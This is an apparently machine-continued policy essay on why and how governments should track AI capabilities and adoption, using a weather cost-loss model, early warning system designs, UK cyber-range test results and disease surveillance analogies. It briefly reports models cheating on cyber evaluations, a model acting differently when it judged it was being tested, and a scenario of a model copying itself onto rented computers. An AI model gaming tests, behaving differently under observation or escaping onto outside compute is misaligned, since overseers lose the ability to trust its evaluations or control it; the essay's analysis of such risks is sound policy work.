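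A finance official in a region with many call centres might think companies oversell AI and intend to refuse a colleague's request for £20 million to prepare for mass layoffs. If surveys show that the call centres barely use AI, he can defend that decision. If the share of calls that AI handles has risen from 2% to 20% in a year, he may change his mind. Measurement sometimes proves sceptics right. Amazon ran an annual competition for robots that pick items from shelves and ended it after 2017 because, as Whittlestone and Clark understood it, progress had been slower than the company hoped.

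In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), two groups with opposing views on AI agree that governments should build the expertise to track its progress and its spread through the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, think it more likely than not that AI will be able to do virtually everything people can within about a decade.

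Kapoor and Narayanan and the forecasters agree less about what the measurements mean. In their essay in Asterisk, both groups say AI could reach top scores on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think this would make the jobs those benchmarks are meant to reflect easy to automate, while the forecasters treat some of the tests as important evidence about how soon AI could take over AI research. Because perfect scores would not settle this disagreement, the two groups are working together on measures that could.

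### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have a simple way to calculate what a warning is worth, which they call the *cost-loss model*. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, traces it to work from the 1960s. Someone can pay a cost *C* for protection or risk a larger loss *L* if a bad event happens. If the probability of the event is *p*, going without protection costs *pL* on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

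*p* > *C*/*L*

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the possible loss. The precaution is worth taking whenever the forecast probability of that loss is above 10%.

Suppose that preparing the region for layoffs costs £20 million and would prevent the entire £100 million loss that layoffs would otherwise cause. The finance official should pay if he thinks layoffs are more than 20% likely, but he puts the probability at 5%, so he refuses. His colleague would pay because she puts it at 30%.

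Now suppose a tracking program can warn them in time. It has a *hit rate* of 80%, meaning that it gives a warning before 80% of real waves of layoffs. Its *false alarm rate* is 10%, meaning that it also gives a warning on 10% of the occasions when no layoffs follow. If the region prepares only after a warning, its average cost in millions of pounds has three parts:

- 0.8*p* × 20 = 16*p* for preparing when layoffs do come
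- 0.2*p* × 100 = 20*p* for layoffs that arrive without a warning
- 0.1(1 − *p*) × 20 = 2 − 2*p* for preparing when no layoffs come

The total with the signal is 2 + 34*p*. Without it, the total is 100*p* for doing nothing or 20 for preparing anyway. The signal's value is the lower of those two totals minus the total with the signal.

| Starting belief that layoffs will come | Best choice without the signal | Average cost without the signal (£m) | Average cost when following the signal (£m) | Value of the signal (£m) |
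|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do nothing | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 5% | Do nothing | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 20% | Either | 20.0 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| 30% | Prepare | 20.0 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| 90% | Prepare | 20.0 | 32.6 | 0 |

The two officials' probabilities differ by a factor of six, but each would still save money by their own estimate. A warning raises the sceptic's probability from 5% to about 30%, so he pays for preparations he would otherwise have refused. If no warning comes, his colleague's probability falls from 30% to about 9%, so she does not spend £20 million that she otherwise would have.

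Somebody who starts at 1% gets nothing from the signal, because even a warning would raise the probability only to about 7%, still below the 20% threshold. Somebody who starts at 90% would prepare with or without a warning, because the absence of one would lower the probability only to about 67%. The signal's value to these two people is zero rather than negative because they can ignore it. With these numbers, the signal is useful only to people who start between about 3% and 53%.

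The signal is most valuable to someone who starts at exactly 20%, where the two choices cost the same. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the general rule that a forecast's relative value peaks when the usual probability of the event equals *C*/*L*. Richardson's *Predictability and Economic Value* uses the model to show how the benefit of forecasts can vary between users. A neighboring region with cheaper retraining or fewer call centres would have a different useful range.

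Reducing false alarms and reducing missed layoffs help different people. Halving the program's false alarm rate to 5% would make the useful range about 1.5% to 54%, which mainly adds people who think layoffs are unlikely. Halving the share of layoffs it misses, from 20% to 10%, would make the range about 2.7% to 69%, which mainly adds people who think layoffs are likely. Stephenson finds the same pattern for very rare events, where average losses depend increasingly on false alarms. A tracking program that wants sceptics to use its warnings should probably reduce its false alarms first.

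The cost of monitoring reduces these savings. If the region paid £1 million for the signal, the useful range would shrink to between about 4.5% and 50%, and the sceptic's gain would fall to £300,000. At £2 million, he would be better off without it. Regions could greatly reduce the cost by sharing it, because one set of measurements can serve many of them. If ten regions split a bill of £2 million, each would pay £200,000.

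The argument for tracking covers many attitudes to AI, but not all. People who are nearly certain either way gain nothing from it, and neither do people whose reasons have nothing to do with capability or adoption. An illustrator who rejects AI because developers trained it on artists' work without permission won't change her mind because of a benchmark score. She might still want to know which publishers use AI so that she can avoid them, but that is a separate decision that requires different data. The argument also leaves out cases where publishing a figure harms the people it describes.

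The calculation also assumes that both officials trust the signal equally. If the sceptic thinks warnings are just as common when no layoffs follow as when layoffs do, a warning gives him no reason to change his estimate, whatever it was. The best reply I have is a track record, but AI has probably caused too few sudden shocks so far to provide one. The 80% and 10% figures are invented.

Weather forecasters can check their hit rates against thousands of past days, while a region may face a wave of AI layoffs only once. A region that would be bankrupted by a loss of £100 million may also care about more than its average loss. In Stephenson's example of a month of frost warnings, average losses were lowest with a false alarm rate of 8%, but a rate of 23% was best for avoiding unusually large losses. Somebody who mainly fears disaster should therefore accept more false alarms, although people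 may start ignoring the warnings. *The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, adds that possibility to the model.

### The evidence dilemma

Tracking can also become a reason to do nothing until more data arrive. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI can advance suddenly, so they often have to act before there is much scientific evidence. Waiting could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the harm. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses the same dilemma for a state government.

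Some people benefit when regulation waits for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how calls for evidence-based policy helped to delay regulation and protect industry in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. An AI company that wanted to avoid regulation could likewise praise every new tracking program and say each year that the results were not yet conclusive.

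The cost-loss model doesn't support that tactic, because it doesn't require conclusive evidence. In the layoffs example, the region should prepare once the probability passes 20%. An official who waits until it reaches 90% would still do nothing at 50%, when the average loss from doing nothing is £50 million and protection costs £20 million. Anyone who asks for more data should be able to say what result would be enough to justify acting.

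A harder problem is that the model assumes the warning comes in time. Suppose that preparing now would prevent the whole loss, but preparing after a warning would prevent only half of it. Following the signal would then cost £(2 + 74*p*) million on average. The official who starts at 30% would expect to pay £24.2 million if she waited, compared with £20 million if she prepared at once. Even with a perfect signal, she would expect to pay £21 million because of the delay, so the critics of waiting are right in her case. The signal would be useful only to people who start between about 8% and 24%.

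Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and they set out 15 goals for doing so. They judge that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States all have substantial room to do more. For example, a government can require companies to report incidents now, without first proving that incidents are common.

The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that early warning systems may also reduce the dilemma. Some companies and governments have tied specific safety measures to new evidence of risk, so that people argue about what to do before the evidence arrives. Others require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so missing data delay the release rather than the regulation. Both approaches need measurements, but neither lets people use missing measurements as an excuse to put off action indefinitely.

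### Resilience without prediction

Another objection is that society can prepare without knowing what is coming. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé present a short guide for policymakers, written with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide recommends making society more resilient by reducing its weak points, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt, instead of relying only on estimates of what will happen and how bad it will be. For example, a region would not need a forecast of AI layoffs to set up a retraining fund for anyone who loses a job, whether because of AI, a factory closure or a trade dispute.

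Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject the kind of probability that the cost-loss model requires. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they argue that a sound probability comes either from many similar past events, as with car insurance, or from a precise model, as with poker. Catastrophic AI risks have neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn against "the false comfort of prediction".

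This is a strong objection to calculating AI policy to the nearest percentage point, but a weaker one to the cost-loss argument for tracking, which works for a wide range of beliefs. The region's signal is worth following whether the chance of layoffs is 4% or 50%, so the officials don't have to agree on a number or even have a precise one. But estimates that differ a thousandfold can't all fall within that range, so the objection still holds for the most extreme risks.

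The case for resilience is strongest when protection is cheap. If retraining cost £1 million instead of £20 million, an official who put the chance of layoffs at 5% should pay for it immediately. Waiting for the signal would cost slightly more on average, about £1.1 million, because the signal sometimes misses. Much of what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend against cyberattacks, such as paying people who find and report software flaws, may also be cheap enough to do without waiting. Expensive or disruptive measures have to be prioritised, because a government can't retrain every office worker or protect every hospital and power grid at once. Data on where people are using AI and where it is failing would help it decide where to begin.

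Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments need such data. They want policies for monitoring how people use AI, what risks arise and what goes wrong, and they complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use it. They note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, depends on news reports and so misses whatever journalists don't cover. They also list early warning systems and mandatory reporting of harmful events among the measures that would help "regardless of the future of AI". In their 2026 essay, they say that resilience itself requires the government to build early warning systems and quickly pass information to the people who have to strengthen their defenses.

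## How a measurement becomes a warning and a response

In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organization, published a plan for the kind of early warning system that Kapoor and Narayanan would later recommend. AI companies were already testing their models for dangerous abilities, but it was unclear what should happen when a test found one. The plan, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), divided the work among three groups. *Finders*, who include company staff, government testers and independent researchers, discover that a model can do something dangerous. *Coordinators* collect the findings, work out which are urgent and pass them to the right people. *Defenders* protect against the danger, for example by restricting access to the model or repairing the software it can attack.

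### From test result to protective action

Suppose a new AI model can break into the software that many hospitals use for patient records. A tester first has to notice this, which is difficult because the test may be too easy or too short, or the model may cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, so a high score may need as much checking as a low one.

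The tester then has to tell somebody. A company may keep quiet because it fears exposing trade secrets or inviting legal trouble. An independent researcher could instead post the details online, where attackers would read them before the hospitals were protected.

Next, a coordinator has to judge how serious the finding is, and experts can disagree about this. AI companies often set a *threshold*, a measured level at which an agreed response begins. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this view on 5 November, almost four months later. A hospital whose protection depended on settling such a disagreement could wait a long time.

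Somebody with authority also has to decide what to do. The Federation's plan would put one agency in charge of each type of threat, such as the Energy Department for nuclear weapons. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the President. Without a named leader, health officials and the cybersecurity agency might each assume that the other was dealing with the hospital software.

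Finally, the software's maker has to write a repair, usually called a patch, and the hospitals have to install it. Some hospitals may run a version that its maker no longer supports, and others may have nobody free to install the patch. Their patients would be no safer, even if the testers and officials had done everything right.

Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted the coordinators to work in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology. The office would cost $8 million a year, including $6 million for 15 staff, and handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report. At 1,000 reports a year, each employee would get a new one every three or four working days, which leaves little time to check a difficult claim. The budget covers sorting the reports and making sure companies comply, but not the defenders'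 work, which would probably cost far more.

### What US and EU law requires

The plan relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn this requirement and asked Congress to write one into law. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a rule for regular reports, so the federal requirement ended with the order. Congress had not replaced it by May 2026, when Kapoor and Narayanan complained about the lack of federal action.

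California's own law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model, and must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027.

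In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". They must also notify the Commission within two weeks when the computing power used to train a model passes a set amount. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

Article 73 of the same EU law covers serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that it has applied since 2 August 2026. But a July amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before then.

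The strictest deadlines in these laws apply to incidents, when something has already gone wrong, whereas the Federation's plan was supposed to pass on a discovery before anybody could misuse it. In the hospital example, the tester's finding would probably not count as an incident under SB 53, and the public might first learn of it from the summary published with the model. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that reporting duties assume the recipient can investigate the problem, contain it and repair the damage, but the laws don't create that ability.

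### How early a warning has to come

*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. If the response takes longer than that, protection arrives too late. AI also keeps improving while people prepare, so a threshold has to be well below the level that would be dangerous. If *L* is the dangerous level, *T* is the total delay in months and *D* is the doubling time in months, the response has to begin when tests show a level of

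*L* / 2^(*T*/*D*)

Suppose a response takes 12 months and test results arrive two months late, so the total delay is 14 months. At the original seven-month doubling time, METR's time horizon doubles twice in that period, so officials have to act when it reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. At the 3.6-month doubling time from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, it doubles almost four times, and they have to act at about a fifteenth. If a time horizon of 160 hours were dangerous, the threshold for acting would fall from 40 hours to about 11.

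The speed of the response matters just as much. The table assumes in every case that results arrive two months late.

| Time needed to respond | Threshold with a 7-month doubling time | Threshold with a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 61% of the dangerous level | 38% |
| 6 months | 45% | 21% |
| 12 months | 25% | 7% |
| 24 months | 8% | 0.7% |

A government that needs two years to respond would have to begin when the time horizon was about one hour, long before most people saw any danger. A government that cut its response time from 12 months to six could wait until the time horizon was three times as long before starting. Shortening the response might be easier than improving the forecast.

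Underestimating how fast a capability grows can leave people unprotected for months. Suppose officials expect a doubling time of seven months and set the threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level, but the true figure is 3.6 months. The capability becomes dangerous 7.2 months after the test, while protection takes 14 months, so people are exposed for almost seven months. Britain's AISI has already had to make a correction of this size. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. With a 14-month delay, the February revision alone would lower the threshold from 30% of the dangerous level to 13%.

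The assumed two-month delay is a little longer than some real ones. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit them. At the faster pace, the leading time horizon would have grown by about a third in those seven weeks. Anthropic knew its own model throughout, so the delay mainly affected outsiders. Infrequent testing can cause a longer delay. If testers examined models only every six months, a model could pass the threshold the day after a test. To allow for that worst case, officials would have to act at about a forty-seventh of the dangerous level instead of a fifteenth.

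All these calculations assume a steady trend and a known danger level, but nobody knows at what time horizon AI becomes dangerous. A very low threshold also causes more false alarms and makes people less willing to pay for protection. Planners can reduce these problems by starting the slow, cheap steps early and leaving the expensive ones until later. A health ministry could choose a supplier and train staff at the low threshold, then replace its old computers only if the capability kept rising.

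### Britain's cyber warnings in 2026

AISI's cyber tests provide a real example of a warning. The institute uses *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported. It also broke into a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had broken into.

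AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). On 1 December the institute announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

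These results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the models. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that testers switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse. The range also had no security team defending it, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

Official warnings followed soon after the April result. By early May the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, was telling organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent software updates, according to OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and cyber defense within months, not years.

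Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates. At the start of November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Some of this patching would have happened even if no one had issued a warning, because AI helps software makers find their own mistakes. The figures also count patches that makers released, but a hospital is protected only once it installs them.

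The organizations that use the software seem to have done less. The summary of the NCSC's November press release *Cyber chief* says buying "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations exposed to longstanding weaknesses. Later that month the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying none of the weaknesses involved were new. Many of the victims could presumably have protected themselves with ordinary maintenance.

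The rise began about five months after AISI's April result. As a warning, the result was right about the general direction but much less clearly right about the cause. AISI had measured new abilities in the strongest models, while the NCSC mostly blamed widely available hacking tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI. Those tools gave attackers no new abilities, so the five months may not count as lead time from a successful warning.

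News of the attacks also came late. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September. Anyone who had waited for figures on harm would have lost about two months.

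On 1 December the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The NCSC advised organizations to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet and to patch the rest within hours rather than days, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The agency also said that its advice was not new and that the AISI results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization.

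The time defenders have depends partly on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In July AISI found that the best of these performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models to match the December results during 2027. If the gap stays the same, they could do so by late spring, although AISI cautions against using its figure to predict how soon open models will repeat the biggest recent jumps. A hospital that needs 12 months to replace its record system would probably finish too late.

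### How adoption data show who is exposed

Capability tests can show that an AI scribe sometimes records the wrong dose, but a health service also needs to know which patients this could affect. Two districts might have the same number of doctors and consultations. In the first, 40% of doctors use the scribe, each for 30% of their consultations, so it writes the notes for 12% of all consultations. In the second, only 20% use it, but each for 90% of their consultations, so it writes the notes for 18%. If the health service has one inspection team, it should probably start in the second district, even though the first has twice as many users. If it had asked doctors only whether they used a scribe, it would have sent the team to the first.

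Cyberattacks are different because the victim doesn't have to use AI. A hospital that bans every chatbot is still exposed if one of its servers has an old flaw and attackers have AI that can find it. The useful figures are how many attackers use AI, how much the hospital depends on its computers, and how quickly it installs patches, none of which appear in business surveys about AI.

### How researchers assess preparedness

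*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting such figures for whole countries and sorting them into three groups. *Vulnerability* covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy dependence on digital services. *Coping capacity* is the ability to respond and recover immediately after a shock, and its indicators include the number of cybersecurity professionals and the share of organizations that install patches. *Adaptive capacity* covers slower changes, such as training more specialists or designing safer software.

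The researchers tried their framework on Australia with public data and identified some possible improvements, including larger stockpiles for health emergencies and better basic security in government. But they couldn't say whether Australia was prepared enough, because nobody had defined "enough". Many of their sources were international rankings, and a country can come first in a ranking where every country is badly prepared. Some indicators are also rough, such as the number of users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers suggest it as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, although most programmers don't work in security.

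Mengesha and colleagues start from what a government would have to do in a crisis. Their method, capability-based planning, comes from military and emergency planning. A "capability" here means something a government can do, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power. They might imagine that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers, then ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether that agency would have the legal power to shut the computers down.

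A planner can easily choose scenarios that look too much alike. Of 15 national scenarios that the US government used in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, and the list of capabilities based on them leaned the same way. Mengesha and colleagues therefore chose 28 scenarios that differ as much as possible, without trying to pick the likeliest. The scenarios cover cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and AI that helps a small group seize power. For each capability in each scenario, raters ask three yes-or-no questions:

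- Would it be relevant?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then score how much it would help and how much harm it might do to others.

The full exercise would take thousands of judgments. By August 2026 the team had rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, so its rankings are mainly a demonstration. All but one of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12, so it could look well prepared on average and still fail completely.

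The method identifies what a government needs, but not whether a particular government has it. Planners would also need thresholds and lead times to decide when to start preparing. The team's most practical suggestions require few resources. A government could name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check that its officials already have working contacts at AI companies and foreign regulators. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by the think tank Chatham House finding that governments built such networks during, rather than before, the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid pandemic. Having the contacts ready would shorten the response, so a government could act in time on a later warning.

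### The risk of false reassurance

Tracking could also make people less prepared. If people expect the charts to show danger coming, they may put off preparing until the charts do. They would be assuming that AI improves along something like a single scale and passes recognizable milestones in order. But AI has often gained abilities in an unexpected order. Chatbots could write fluent essays while they still struggled to count the letters in a word. A dangerous ability could likewise appear before the milestones people expected to come first.

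If AI abilities usually improved together, a test of one would reveal something about the others. But the dangerous abilities might also arrive together, so by the time a model could cause a small accident that alarmed everyone, it might also be able to cause a disaster.

Some of the 2026 results support the objection. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of its attempts, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of its completed runs, so a threshold of 20% success would have given no advance warning. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin).

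Tests can also fail to show how capable a model is. In a preliminary evaluation, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Models may also act differently when they think they are being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how this changed the model's behavior. If thinking it was being tested usually made the model more cautious, the audits would make it seem safer than it is.

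Trusting a test too much can lead to the wrong decision. In the earlier layoffs example, the official started with an estimate of 30% and decided not to prepare when no warning came. That was sensible if the test's hit rate was 80%. If it was only 40%, her estimate should have fallen only to 22%, which is still above the 20% at which preparing was worth the money, so not preparing would have been a mistake.

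This is a good reason to distrust reassuring results, but less of a reason to stop tracking. People can be complacent without data too, and a government with no tests would have had less reason to prepare in April. Testers can also make sudden jumps in results less likely by measuring partial progress. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but averaged 16 of the 32 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. Someone who counted steps would have seen progress before the first complete success.

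Decision-makers can also agree in advance to treat an unclear result as a warning. OpenAI did something like this before it released Astra. Under the company's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Early tests could not rule this out, so OpenAI expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. AISI's December results later supported the "Critical" rating.

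That rule works only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for. For other dangers, the lack of a warning is almost no evidence of safety, so a government has to rely on preparations that help in many kinds of crisis, such as backups of hospital records that staff have practiced restoring.

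## What disease surveillance teaches about tracking AI

Health agencies also have to prepare for dangers nobody has listed in advance, usually with late and incomplete data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these agencies' methods to track the harm that AI causes. Some methods transfer well, but others depend on laws and laboratories that have no real equivalent in AI.

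### How health agencies count disease

Counting cases of a disease starts with a *case definition*, a fixed rule for what qualifies as a case. In the United States, a patient has "influenza-like illness" if they have a temperature of at least 37.8°C and a cough or sore throat. This rule misses some flu and includes some other infections, but clinics in Ohio and Texas use the same rule, so their errors are similar and officials can compare their figures.

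The law requires doctors and laboratories to report some diseases, which are called *notifiable*. Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful*, an essay by the former New York City health official Jay Varma, describes the usual route. A doctor takes a sample, a laboratory identifies the germ, and the laboratory tells a state or local health agency. The test separates people who have the disease from people who only have similar symptoms. In practice, many reports still arrive by fax or phone, staff have to remove duplicates, and a laboratory may stop reporting when it changes its software. The health department may not notice until someone asks why that laboratory hasn't reported a case for three months.

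Flu is too common for agencies to count every case, so they rely partly on *sentinel* clinics, a selected group that reports each week how many patients it saw and how many of them had flu-like illness. If that share rises from 3% to 6%, officials can see that flu is spreading without knowing the national total.

The latest case counts are nearly always too low because some reports arrive late. Agencies correct for this by *nowcasting*, or estimating the current total from the reports they have so far. If 40% of cases usually reach the agency within a week and 80 have arrived by then, the true number is probably about 200. The estimate will be wrong if the delays change, for example because laboratories fall behind during a large outbreak.

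Agencies also need to know when to act. In the part of Africa where meningitis epidemics are common, World Health Organization guidance sets two thresholds for most districts. Officials investigate and prepare when there are three suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week, and start mass vaccination when there are ten.

No single surveillance system can serve every purpose. In National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026), the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch compares surveillance to a Swiss Army knife, with a different tool for each purpose. An agency looking for a new disease should test the people most likely to have it, but it needs a representative sample to learn how common the disease is. The British institute's cyber tests take the first approach. They measure what the strongest models can do, but not how often AI-assisted attacks hit ordinary companies.

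### What AI tracking has and lacks

| Disease surveillance | Closest AI equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | OECD definitions of AI incidents and hazards | Definitions narrow enough for consistent counts |
| Notifiable diseases | Incident reports under EU and Californian law | Less serious harms, and public access to the reports |
| Laboratory test | Investigations into whether AI caused the harm | A routine test and somebody responsible for running it |
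| Sentinel clinics | Repeated surveys, such as the yearly one of British GPs | Workplaces that regularly report both AI use and AI errors |
| Number of people exposed | Adoption figures | Figures on use for most products and types of harm |
| Threshold for action | AI companies' capability thresholds | Thresholds based on actual harm |

The OECD's definitions of AI incidents and hazards are very broad. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an *incident* as an event in which AI leads to harm, and a *hazard* as one in which it plausibly could. The entries for 19 October 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include AI agents that broke into more than 100 company websites, a YouTube test of AI video summaries that might reduce creators' advertising income, and a plan for a data centre in Nova Scotia. It is hard to say what a count of such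 different entries measures.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) suggest asking narrower questions that specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. For example, a health service could ask how many of the consultations that an AI scribe documented each month ended with a wrong dose in the record. Unlike a general total of AI incidents, the answer could help it decide whether to keep using the scribe.

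Legal reporting duties cover only the most serious incidents, which is a little like requiring hospitals to report measles deaths but not measles cases. Reports in the EU go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish them.

AI has no equivalent of a laboratory test to confirm that it was used, and this is probably harder to fix. A mother who gets a call from a criminal imitating her daughter's voice and asking for money may never learn whether the criminal used AI or did a good impression. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the AI developer was unknown in more than a third of recorded incidents since 2023.

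Self-driving cars come closest to having proper surveillance. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their mileage once a year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the news-based AI Incident Database. The database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). A statistical method found five turning points in the state's figures, only two of which appeared in the database.

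This comparison is a little unfair to the database, which includes crashes outside California and some involving Teslas with human drivers. The state's reports also include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. But for most kinds of AI harm, the news-based record is the only one, so nobody can check how much it misses.

The Californian figures also show why exposure matters. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly level between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate per million miles driven seemed to fall, although the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

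Mengesha and colleagues tried a similar calculation for chatbots. They estimated that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The rising total matters to a crisis service planning its staffing, while a regulator needs the rate to judge whether chatbots are becoming safer.

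Both estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's own figures for how many of its users show signs of suicidal intent and how well its models respond. The researchers applied these figures to every other company's chatbots. After allowing for rough margins of error, they estimated a 59% probability that the rate had fallen while use grew, and a 10% probability that the rate had risen. The remaining 31% or so covered results too close to call.

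### The comparison with early Covid-19

Two people who work in AI have used the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic to argue that the public is underestimating the technology. In September 2025, one of them, Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who helped create the game-playing system AlphaGo, compared talk of an AI slowdown with early reactions to the virus. He wrote that commentators had failed to take the pandemic seriously even when its scale "was obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends", according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*.

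In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, asked readers of his essay *Something big is happening in AI* to "think back to February 2020". He thought AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid (Shumer, 2026). People have read the essay more than 70 million times, according to Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*.

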